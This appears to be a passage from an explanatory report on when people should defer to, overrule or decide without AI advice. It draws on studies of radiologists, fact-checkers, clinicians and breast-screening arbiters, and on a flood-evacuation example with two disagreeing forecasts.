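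People can defer both too much and too little because they favour advice that agrees with them. This protects them from a faulty machine when their first impression is right, but when it is wrong, a machine that makes the same mistake makes it harder to correct. Agudo and colleagues describe an American experiment in which people were more inclined to follow an algorithm when its advice matched a prejudice by rating a Black defendant as high-risk or a white defendant as low-risk.

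Deference also seems to depend largely on how competent people believe the machine is compared with themselves. The physicians who deferred to the failing heart-sound system had read that it was 96% accurate. In another study that Agudo and colleagues discuss, people learned that a program for predicting reoffending was 68% accurate, and only a minority changed their prediction after seeing the program's. Inexperienced readers of scans were easier to sway than experienced ones. Confident experts may instead trust their own answers too much, since strong quiz teams were especially prone to keep a wrong answer that one agent had confirmed.

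How readily people defer also depends on the subject. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants followed a single system more readily on income than on reoffending or dating. One person judging defendants said they couldn't let the AI take responsibility. An evacuation decision involves numbers, like the income question, and people's lives, like the reoffending question, so it is hard to say how readily an emergency manager would defer.

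Working conditions probably make people more likely to defer. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, says over-reliance is a particular risk under time pressure or heavy workload. The law may add to the pressure. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Agudo and colleagues modelled their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Some of that agreement must be deserved, because the 18% figure doesn't cover the prisoners it rates as low-risk. But the officials agree with the system far more often than participants did in the same researchers' laboratory experiments, where five people in six refused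 to accept the wrong assessment.

### Comparing the safeguards

Warnings are easy to give, and some evidence supports them. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), people selected job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who read beforehand that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who read instead that they were responsible for the decision did not. Participants who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, though this is a correlation and careful people may do both. Kupfer and colleagues also cite older flight-simulator studies in which responsibility for the outcome did reduce automation bias, so the finding about responsibility isn't settled.

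In other cases, warnings have failed. According to the review for sonographers, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed incorrect AI advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. Training can also fall short. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers. Those whose AI suggestions were accurate in all six cases averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions contained errors in three of the cases averaged 73.3%. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

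A more promising kind of training lets people see the machine fail. In the process-control experiments that Kupfer and colleagues review, operators who had experienced a system's errors during training relied on it less afterwards. Quiz players also got quick feedback about their agents. When the agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time early on and 75% later, and they improved most clearly on the hardest questions. With experience, people can learn where the machine tends to be wrong, which they can't learn from a general warning. The town's staff would have to get that experience from exercises based on past floods, because real floods are too rare.

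The evidence that explanations help is weaker than their popularity suggests. Bihorac also describes an American study of 457 clinicians assessing patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore it. An explanation can even make a wrong answer more convincing. In one of the Lahore cases, the AI supported a wrong diagnosis with the results of a muscle test that the physicians had never received.

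In the quiz, explanations that cited specific clues from the question made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. But players also trusted explanations for superficial features, such as quotations, although signs of sound reasoning predicted correct answers better. Confidence scores were even less useful, and when players and agents disagreed, choosing by the agents' stated confidence was little better than guessing. So a manager who sees "90% confident" beside one forecast and "70% confident" beside the other learns very little unless someone has checked both systems' figures against the same floods.

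Having people judge before they see the AI's advice has the most direct tests behind it, but recent results for the final decision are discouraging. It does produce a written record of each person's initial answer, which an organisation can use to measure how often its staff give up right answers. Schlicker and colleagues could measure this only in the group that had answered first. They add that forming an independent view may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills. Agudo and colleagues propose that people judge first, the AI then offer a second opinion, and another person or a committee examine any discrepancy. Their experiments support the first step, but they did not test the full arrangement.

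The remaining safeguard is to hide the advice entirely. People's first answers in the judge-first experiments suggest that this helps when the machine is wrong. Physicians' unaided accuracy held steady while the heart-sound system's accuracy fell sharply, and the Spanish participants did much better before seeing the wrong assessment than after. None of the other safeguards protected people as reliably against bad advice.

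But hiding the advice also removes its benefit when the machine is right. In the first Spanish experiment, 63% of people who had seen the machine's correct assessments judged both of those cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who hadn't yet seen them. The second experiment, which had more cases and a finer scale, found no significant difference. The loss would have been greater in the quiz, where teams that kept their first answers would have been right 43% of the time instead of 82%.

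## When do people decide better without the AI's advice?

People sometimes decide worse with advice than without it, even when it comes from a system that is better at the task than they are. An ideal reasoner may be misled by a forecast on a particular night, but over many nights she will decide at least as well with it as without it, because she gives it exactly the weight it deserves, including none if it is worthless. If duty engineers reasoned this way, they should always see both flood forecasts, and the human-only path would only throw information away.

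### How good advice can hurt

One possible cause is that people give advice the wrong weight. Relying on it too much is automation bias, which has obvious harms. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) prove in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that giving advice too little weight wastes some of its benefit but, on its own, never moves people from a better decision to a worse one. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a flood at 15%, and a forecast ought to raise that to 30%. If he moves only to 18%, he stays below the town's 20% threshold for evacuating and keeps everyone at home, as he would have done without the forecast. If he moves to 22%, he evacuates, as the ideal reasoner would.

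Counting the same evidence twice does more damage. Suppose the river tops the levee on 5% of nights like this one, and an upstream gauge shows a reading that is three times as likely on those nights as on others. The reading raises the engineer's estimate to about 14%. A forecasting system that uses the same gauge also gives 14%, so its forecast adds no new evidence. But if he treats the forecast as independent evidence, he multiplies the odds by three again, reaches 32% and evacuates 900 homes.

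He can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose the system has all his evidence plus the rainfall radar, which is reassuring, and gives a 9% chance of a flood. He should then lower his estimate from 14% to 9%. But if he treats the 9% as further evidence of a flood because it is above the usual 5%, he raises his estimate to 23%. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect or, in a more general form, signal dependence neglect.

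People may also put less effort into a case once they have an answer to rely on. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI assessments reduced people's effort by nearly 40%. Overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI.

### Radiologists with and without AI predictions

Agarwal and colleagues tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Most of the participants came from companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists read X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). Every radiologist worked under all four combinations of these conditions, and some read the same patients' X-rays in all four, with at least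 two weeks between readings.

CheXpert, the AI system, is an image classifier from 2019 that uses only the X-ray, so the clinical history was contextual information it lacked. That history can matter a good deal. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung may be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pneumonia, while cancer becomes more likely if there is no cough.

Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the right answer. Those specialists had the clinical history, which may have biased the comparison in favour of readers who also had it.

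By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best combination of its predictions and a radiologist's own judgement would have beaten 86% of them. But showing radiologists the predictions did not significantly improve their performance on average, whereas showing them the clinical history did, bringing their probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdicts.

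Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' own probabilities 18% closer to the AI's. On average, the resulting gains and losses in accuracy cancelled out. The predictions made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when it gave a probability somewhere in the middle. They also reduced accuracy when a radiologist working unaided would have been confident that nothing was wrong.

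To find out why, the researchers fitted a simple equation to the radiologists' answers, using the logarithm of the odds that a condition was present:

log-odds with advice = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without advice)

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and counts only the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her. The radiologists' answers fit best with b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, which means they gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve. They also treated that evidence as independent, as if none of it came from the X-ray they were looking at.

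Underweighting alone could not have made anyone worse, so the harm probably came from double counting. In 22.5% of readings, the AI's prediction should have moved the radiologist's estimate one way, but treating it as independent evidence would have moved the estimate the other way, as with the engineer who goes up to 23%. On those readings, seeing the prediction moved estimates further from the specialists' verdict by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the quarter of readings where double counting should do no harm, it moved them closer by 0.095. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis. The radiologists also varied a lot, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

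Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same experiment with 15 findings instead of two and a simpler measure, the share of yes-or-no answers that matched the specialists. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it, a difference too small to settle whether radiologists decide better without it. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy also gained more. The confidence result was not significant in several of Martin's checks, so it would be a weak basis for choosing staff. It is plausible, though, because people who know how often they are wrong can better judge when to take the AI's advice.

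### Why the best design rarely uses assisted radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. They did this mainly for airspace opacity, the cloudy patch described above. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and varied the cost of missing the condition. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case, because the radiologist's time isn't worth paying for. If a miss is very costly, radiologists should read about 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction.

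A radiologist assisted by AI is the best choice for few cases. When the AI is confident that the condition is absent, its prediction improves the radiologist's reading, but the AI does even better alone and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, but their readings get worse when they see its prediction. Readings also took about 4% longer with the predictions.

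By the same calculation, an ideal reasoner would be worth assisting on many more cases. So the result depends on how these radiologists used advice, and better training could change it. However, their training before the experiment had already included the system's test results and 50 example patients with its output.

### Dividing the work between people and AI

The fact-checking experiment in Agarwal and colleagues' other study used a simpler task, members of the public and far more judgements. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. They could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Beside each statement they saw an estimate of the probability that it was true from OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading model, which had no web access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities.

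The study summarises people's performance with a function V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated AI assessment that it is true with probability x. Without a person, the best answer is "true" if x is above 50% and "false" if it is below, which is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). A person should decide when V(x) is higher than that, and the AI should decide when it is lower.

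When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, people judged it correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But when the AI gave a chance below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than they would have by copying the AI's answer. The best design therefore automates those confident cases and sends the rest to people.

The researchers also used V(x) to predict how other ways of dividing the work would perform, assuming that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. In September 2024 they tested these predictions on 80,000 new judgements.

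| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI on confident cases, assisted people on the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI on confident cases, unaided people on the rest | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Assisted people on everything | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI on everything | 73.3% | No people involved |
| Unaided people on everything | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessments of the rest made no significant difference. An assessment near 50% contains little information, so people lose little by not seeing it. This supports hiding advice less strongly than the radiology result, where uncertain advice did harm rather than simply failing to help. People spent about 16 seconds per statement when the assessments were hidden and 20 seconds when they were shown, averaged over all statements, including the automated ones. Part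 of this saving arose because the design that hid the assessments automated slightly more cases.

Having unaided people decide everything was by far the worst design. Since about 65% of the statements were true, someone who answered "true" every time would have done almost as well. The human-only path did well in this experiment only after the AI had sorted the cases.

People who receive only the uncertain cases learn something from how the cases were sorted. Participants in this design knew that 57% of the statements they received were true, but they had no assessment of any particular statement. It may be good to tell them only this much. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Bondi and colleagues in which people performed better when they knew that an AI had passed them a case but did not see its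 prediction.

Unaided people did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because statements that were easy for the AI were also easier for people. This slightly violates the assumption behind V(x), which works best when people and the AI have separate information. Where both work from the same image, as in radiology, a hospital would be wise to test the chosen design directly.

The fact-checkers, unlike the radiologists, trusted their own evidence too much, though they gave the AI's evidence roughly the right weight. When they were certain that a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised the accuracy of fact-checkers who had the AI's help by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their use of the AI's evidence would have added only 0.1. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities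 but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice. If so, organisations should teach experts about the AI and give amateurs feedback on their own mistakes.

Reduced effort mattered less. When people saw the AI's assessments, they spent 45 seconds on a statement instead of 48, and the information they gathered themselves was hardly any worse. The clearest exception was statements the AI confidently rated false, where people's own evidence pointed to the right answer about three percentage points less often.

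### When a person and an AI beat both

Much of the earlier research, including a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, was about the broader question of whether people with AI advice outperform people or AI alone. Two papers from 2026 try to state mathematically when people decide better without the advice.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) splits the effect of advice into two parts. The gain from advice equals the value its new information would have if the person used it perfectly, minus the loss from the person's mistakes in using it. Advice makes decisions worse when that loss is greater than the value of the new information.

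A second source that adds new information can help far more than either source's accuracy alone would suggest. In one of their examples, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each catch 70% of cases and raise false alarms for 1% of healthy people. One positive result raises the chance of disease to only 6.5%, but independent positive results from both raise it to 83%. Floods that top a levee are also rare, so the same reasoning supports showing the engineer a forecast based on different evidence from his own.

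The argument weakens as the evidence overlaps. Amin and colleagues define overlap, λ, as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. They then assume that the person weighs everything correctly except that she treats the AI's advice as independent. Let τ₀ be the precision of the background knowledge everyone starts with, τₕ the precision of the person's own evidence and τₐ that of the AI's, where higher precision means less uncertainty. Advice then helps the person only if

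τₐ > (τ₀ + τₕ)(2λ − 1).

If overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative and advice always helps. Above one half, weak advice hurts because the harm from repeated information outweighs the benefit of new information. Even when advice helps, the person may still do worse than the AI alone. The table shows which arrangement is best when the person's own evidence and the background knowledge are equally precise, with the AI's precision given as a multiple of the person's.

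| Overlap | Person alone is best | Assisted person is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | Up to 1.55 | Above 1.55 |
| 67% | Below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | Above 1.10 |
| 85% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When overlap is high, it is better to rely on either the person or the AI, whichever is better, because combining them makes decisions worse. This resembles the radiology result, where both worked from the same X-ray. The exact thresholds are less reliable, because nobody has yet measured λ for a real task and real people make other mistakes at the same time, as the radiologists did when they gave the AI too little weight.

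Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, count right and wrong answers without assuming anything about how people reason. Their result applies when any answer the person and the AI agree on becomes final. The final decisions are then more accurate than both the person alone and the AI alone if and only if the person is right more often than not in the disagreements where the person's answer is chosen, and the AI is right more often than not in those where its answer is chosen.

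They applied this to seven sets of medical data in which clinicians judged a case, saw an AI's answer and decided again. In three sets, the final decisions were better than both the clinicians' first judgments and the AI's answers. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and clinicians who overruled it were wrong more often than right. On knee scans, for example, they kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times and were right 202 times (46%).

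Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's readiness to correct it. But their own counts suggest that clinicians were too ready to overrule the AI. In all four data sets, clinicians rejected correct advice and kept a wrong answer more than five times as often as they gave up a right answer for bad advice. A strong AI also makes success harder for a simpler reason: when it disagrees with someone less accurate, it is usually the one that is right.

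These data also contain evidence against hiding the AI's advice. In all seven sets, the clinicians' final decisions were more accurate than their first answers. Some of the improvement may have come from looking twice, since in one set of bowel examinations clinicians reached the right answer 245 times after their first answer and the AI's had both been wrong. In addition, five of the seven AI systems were simulated. Even so, an organisation cannot assume that its staff will resemble the radiologists who gained nothing on average.

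### What better models change

The case for leaving decisions to people weakens as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues used V(x) to estimate how fact-checking would change if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. With web search, Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly, compared with 73.3% for GPT-4o. The best design would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would show them Sol's assessment. This would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, to roughly 86.7%, because a person is barely better than the model on most of those statements.

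Giving people the final say on every statement would now lower accuracy. If they decided after seeing Sol's assessment of each one, estimated accuracy would be 83.0%, more than three percentage points below Sol's accuracy on its own.

Nobody has run this experiment with Sol, so the estimate assumes that people would respond to Sol's probabilities the same way they responded to GPT-4o's in 2024. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent mistakes, they traced 12 to a wrong or ambiguous label in the answer key.

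When the researchers left Sol without web search, which people still had, it was right 80.4% of the time, and people would have added only 0.7 points. Sol's ability to look things up therefore wasn't the only reason people lost their advantage, and finding facts that the model couldn't look up helped little on this task.

Amin and colleagues conclude from their mathematical model that if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better, automation eventually becomes the better option. But the model also assumes that an AI becomes more precise by gathering more of the evidence available to it, and that some evidence is unavailable. If enough of what matters is unavailable, the AI may never do better than the person. For example, a better flood model trained on the same river records still has no information about the gap in the barrier.

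Such knowledge helps more in some cases than in others. The clinical histories improved the radiologists' probabilities by only 4% on average, although a cough could change a particular patient's diagnosis. A gap in the barrier on the night of a flood could well matter more than anything in either forecast, but on most nights there is no gap and the engineer has no information that the systems lack.

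### Two forecasts instead of one

None of these experiments gave people two AI systems that disagreed, so applying their results to the emergency manager is an inference. The closest match is a single uncertain system, because the town's two forecasts average 22.5%, very near its 20% threshold. Advice from such a system made the radiologists' decisions worse and did not help the fact-checkers. This supports sending the case to the engineer without the forecasts.

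However, whether an assessment counts as uncertain depends on the threshold for acting. The fact-checking study treats both kinds of error as equally bad, so an assessment of 50% is the least helpful. But a town that should evacuate at 20% should clearly evacuate at a calibrated 50%. If A had given 70% and B 40%, the systems would have been further apart than they are tonight, but both assessments would have justified evacuation, and there would be little reason to withhold them from anyone.

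A second system also gives people another opportunity to count the same evidence again. If the engineer and both systems all rely on the same upstream gauge, he may count one reading three times. Hiding the forecasts prevents this, but a better display might too. Amin and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, interfaces that separate what is new in the advice from what the person already has. The engineer's screen could show that the gauge alone implies 14% and that the radar lowers the figure to 9%. He would then have the system's extra evidence without mistaking it for a reason to worry.

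The best reason to let the engineer decide is that he knows about the gap in the barrier. The manager could remove that advantage by asking both suppliers to rerun their forecasts with a lower levee. A levee's height is a single number, so it is easier to supply than clinical histories, which privacy rules make hard for hospitals to assemble for training an AI. If both systems can take the lower height into account in time, the engineer no longer has any evidence that they lack, and the manager has much less reason to prefer his unaided judgement to their forecasts.

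## How can people break a deadlock between AI systems?

Suppose both suppliers rerun their forecasts with the lower levee and the systems still give opposite advice. The emergency manager could follow a standing rule about which system to trust, run another AI system, look for more information, let a default action take effect, or hand the dispute to a human tie-breaker. These options only affect cases where the systems disagree, so only their performance in those cases matters.

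### How often a tie-breaker has to be right

Take two systems that each answer a share p of yes-or-no questions correctly and whose errors are independent. Both are right on p² of cases, and they disagree on 2p(1 − p). If a person settles the disagreements and is right on a share h of them, total accuracy is

p² + 2p(1 − p)h.

With p = 0.9 and h = 0.7, that comes to 0.81 + 0.18 × 0.7 = 0.936, or 93.6%. Always following one system would give 90%, so the person adds 3.6 percentage points. The table gives the results for other values of h. Its last column uses the earlier example of correlated errors, in which the two systems are wrong together in 5% of cases.

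| Share of disputes the tie-breaker gets right | Total accuracy, independent errors | Total accuracy, correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 88.2% | 89% |
| 50% (same as following either system) | 90% | 90% |
| 60% | 91.8% | 91% |
| 70% | 93.6% | 92% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 94% |
| 100% | 99% | 95% |

The 50% break-even point applies only to equally accurate systems. If one system is better, the person has to be right in more of the disagreements than that system is. Suppose A is 95% accurate and B is 85% accurate, again with independent errors. A alone is right in 14.25% of cases and B alone in 4.25%, so A is right in 77% of their disagreements. A person who is right in 70% of those disagreements would bring total accuracy to 93.7%, below the 95% from always following A.

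A tie-breaker's overall record is a poor guide to h, because disputed cases are often the hard ones. In the independent example, an engineer who is right on 95% of undisputed nights and 70% of disputed ones would score 90.5% overall and look as good as either machine. The town needs to know the engineer's record on disputed nights.

### Priority rules and further systems

A priority rule is free and instant, and when one system is clearly better, other methods can struggle to improve on it. But the town first has to find out which system is better. If A is right in 65% of disputes, the town would need about 85 past disputes with known outcomes to have a good chance of telling that from an even split. If the systems disagree on 18% of cases, collecting that many disputes would take about 470 cases. A town with one river won't have that many, but a supplier that serves hundreds of rivers might.

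In theory, a third AI system is the best tie-breaker if its errors are independent of the others'. If it is 90% accurate, like the others, it gets 90% of disputes right and raises total accuracy to 97.2%. Correlated errors can remove most of that gain, so whether the third system works from different evidence should matter more to a buyer than its overall accuracy.

### When more information is worth getting

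Of these options, only gathering more information can change what everyone knows about the river. It is worth doing if it could change the decision. The town's two forecasts average 22.5%, close to its 20% threshold, so almost any relevant finding could do that.

Suppose the manager knows about the gap in the barrier but not how deep it is. An inspection is equally likely to show that the gap is deep enough to matter, which would put the chance of flooding at 40%, or too shallow to matter, which would put it at 5%. Let an evacuation cost 1 and prevent a loss of 5 if there is a flood. Without the inspection, the chance of flooding is 22.5%, so staying has an expected cost of 5 × 0.225 = 1.125, and evacuating is the better choice at a cost of 1. With the inspection, the town evacuates half the time at a cost of 1 and stays the other half at an expected cost of 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, for an average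 of 0.625. The inspection is therefore worth up to three-eighths of the cost of an evacuation, minus any loss caused by the delay.

If both forecasts had been above 30% and no likely finding could bring the average below 20%, the same inspection would not have helped with this decision. Staff who keep phoning the suppliers for another run should ask themselves what result would change the plan.

### Switching off when two sensors disagree

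A default action can end a deadlock without anyone working out which source is right. The Boeing 737 MAX now has such a default. Two sensors measure the aircraft's angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A flight computer with two contradictory readings has much the same problem as the emergency manager, although the sensors aren't AI systems. When the angle is high, an automatic function called MCAS moves part of the tail to push the nose down. The original version acted on a single sensor, and false readings set it off repeatedly before two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

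The revised software compares both sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches off MCAS and a related trim function for the rest of the flight, according to the American aviation regulator's review summary (FAA, 2020). A warning light comes on, but the pilots don't have to decide which sensor to believe before the software acts. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees because sensor tolerances and uneven airflow on the two sides of the fuselage cause smaller differences in normal flight.

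If the electronics detect that one sensor's circuit has failed, MCAS keeps running on the other sensor. It shuts down when the two disagree and the computer can't tell which has failed. Comparing the sensors is necessary because a bent or badly calibrated one still sends readings that look valid.

Switching off is acceptable here because the aircraft can fly and land safely without MCAS. The FAA's binding order, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), sets out the principle that a system must remain available after a single failure if safe flight depends on it, but may shut down if pilots can do without it. The town has no safe default like this, because staying put could cost lives.

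Two sensors can also agree and both be wrong, so the redesign limits what MCAS can do. It now activates only once each time the angle becomes high, and the pilots can always hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. An organisation that lets agreed AI answers take effect automatically could limit the resulting actions in a similar way.

American law now also requires a third source of angle-of-attack data. Airlines will have three years after the approval of the 737-10, a new variant, to fit it to their existing fleets, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*. An FAA notice describes the source as "synthetic", which normally means that software estimates the angle from other flight data instead of measuring it with another vane. In June 2026, Boeing expected the variant to be certified by the end of the year, according to Choi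 (2026) in *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* on the company's website.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

The best-tested arrangement with a human tie-breaker is the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second, unaided person settles any disagreement between a person and an AI system. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared it with ordinary AI advice on 10 data sets containing 41,809 human decisions. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested.

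The tree was more accurate on all 10, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled estimate. It needed the second person in 22% of cases for book reviews and 49% for detecting fake hotel reviews. The researchers calculated these results by pairing judgments that people had already made alone. None of those people knew they were breaking a tie, and a real tie-breaker might take more care if she knows the case is disputed.

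Most of the gain came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. People who received correct advice that contradicted their own answer adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas unaided tie-breakers chose the correct answer in 71% of such disputes. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong, because tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for advised people. Advised people mostly kept their first answer, which helped only when that answer was right. Tie-breakers had no first answer to defend. They couldn't copy the AI's answer without seeing it, but they often made the same mistake because they found the same cases misleading.

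Disputes in which the AI was right made up 21% of all cases, and those in which it was wrong made up 13%. Weighting the 71% and 47% by those shares implies that the tie-breakers were right in about 62% of disputes, about the same as the AI. So on these pooled figures the tree beat advice but did no better than copying the AI, although the balance varied between data sets. The tree is most appealing where the law or professional rules require a person to approve every decision anyway.

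If everyone's errors are independent and people have accuracy pₕ and the AI pₐ, the tree's accuracy is

pₕpₐ + pₕ(1 − pₐ)pₕ + (1 − pₕ)pₐpₕ.

The first term covers cases that the first person and the AI both get right. The second covers disputes where the first person is right and the second person agrees with them, and the third covers disputes where the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If people's accuracy is 0.7 and the AI's is 0.8, the sum is 0.560 + 0.098 + 0.168 = 0.826, which is better than either alone. If people's accuracy is 0.51, the sum is 0.408 + 0.052 + 0.200 = 0.660, far below the AI's 0.8. The tree improves on an AI this accurate only if people are right more than two-thirds of the time.

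The real data contain a similar failure. People could tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues also compared the tree with 16 versions of advice that came with explanations. The tree was clearly better in 11 comparisons, about equal in two, and worse in three, all three on the hotel reviews.

The choice of tie-breaker therefore matters a great deal. In the five data sets that allowed the comparison, people of middling skill did 9.7 percentage points better in the tree than with advice when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third of participants, but 3.3 points worse when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. It makes sense to put the most experienced person second, where she sees only the disputes.

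*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with a majority vote of three people on six data sets. The tree used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate. In the example where people have an accuracy of 0.7 and the AI has 0.8, a three-person vote would reach only 0.784. It would take an average of 2.42 human judgments per case if the third person votes only when the first two disagree, while the tree takes 1.38. The tree's advantage shrinks if people and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, and the tree does worse than the vote if the AI is much less accurate than the people.

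The tree has two people and one AI system, whereas the emergency manager has two AI systems and one engineer. Which is better depends on how accurate the AI systems are. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI system 90%, the tree is right 86.8% of the time, which is worse than the AI system alone. Two such systems with the engineer as tie-breaker are right 93.6% of the time if he is right on 70% of disputes and the systems' errors are independent, or 92% with the correlated errors in the table. The engineer decides at most 18% of cases. But nobody looks at the rest, whereas in the tree at least one person has judged each case and agreed with the outcome.

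### Tie-breaking in hospitals

In English breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements in a step called arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when Google's AI system replaces the second reader. They used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, and 22 specialists working in pairs repeated the arbitration.

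On the mammograms the AI could process, ordinary human readings fell by half. Arbitrations rose by 142% at one centre (from 891 to 2,158) and by 22% at the other (from 2,558 to 3,125). The first centre arbitrates only disagreements, and the AI disagreed with the first reader much more often than a human colleague had. The second centre already arbitrates every case that either reader wants to investigate further, so it had more arbitrations to begin with. The AI could not process 8.7% of the women's mammograms, which would still need two human readers.

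Warren and colleagues estimate overall savings in reading time of 36% and 44% at the two centres, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading. Under that assumption, their published counts seem to give a saving of only about a third at each centre. Either way the saving is large, but work shifts from routine reading to arbitration, which is harder and which fewer people at a hospital may be able to do.

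The arbiters first looked at the mammograms, including any from the woman's previous screening, and then saw the first reader's opinion and images on which the AI had marked suspicious areas. The trial therefore tested AI-assisted tie-breaking and can't show how the arbiters would have done without the AI.

After arbitration, the AI arrangement detected 49.2% of cancers and two human readers detected 48.0%, a difference well within the margin the researchers had set for calling the two equivalent. Both figures are low because they count cancers that doctors found up to 39 months later. The AI had flagged many of these early. Before arbitration, the first reader or the AI had flagged 34% of the cancers that would otherwise have been found at the next screening, compared with 13% for two human readers. Arbitration reduced these figures to 8.1% and 5.5%, respectively.

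The arbiters overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer. In 36 of the 84 cases with a recorded location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbiter who found nothing there had good reason to reject the recall. The arbiters also rejected 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 mistaken recalls, sparing those women further tests. They avoided about 25 needless recalls for each early cancer they missed, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how one weighs the two.

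Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, studied tie-breakers who had not seen the AI's output. Three specialists had independently labelled 6,904 photographs of the back of the eye for three diseases. The researchers combined the AI's answer with one specialist's label and used another specialist's label to settle disagreements. This took 1.02 to 1.11 human readings per photograph instead of 2.00 to 2.10, a reduction of 46% to 49%.

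For two of the diseases, diabetic retinopathy and blocked retinal veins, accuracy was about the same as with human readers alone. For age-related macular degeneration, on which the specialists often disagreed, the result depended on which two of them worked with the AI. The three possible pairs caught 84%, 92% and 95% of cases with the AI, but raised more false alarms than the three specialists without it, who caught 85%.

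The human tie-breakers corrected false alarms much more reliably than misses. For macular degeneration, they corrected 64% to 94% of the AI's false alarms but only 3% to 30% of its misses, because both specialists had to spot what the AI had overlooked. A human tie-breaker therefore works better with an AI set to flag many cases, as in this study, than with one set to flag few. These results call for caution because two of the four researchers work for the company that makes the AI, and the answer key was developed from the same specialists' labels, which favours the human readers.

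The two hospital studies differ in too many ways to show whether arbiters should see the AI's output. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same disputed mammograms to some arbiters with the AI's marks and to others without them.

### Letting the AI systems argue

A tie-breaker could instead hear each system's case. Researchers have studied this as debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a judge picks one. The judge's decision is still AI-assisted, but the judge hears arguments for both answers instead of a single recommendation.

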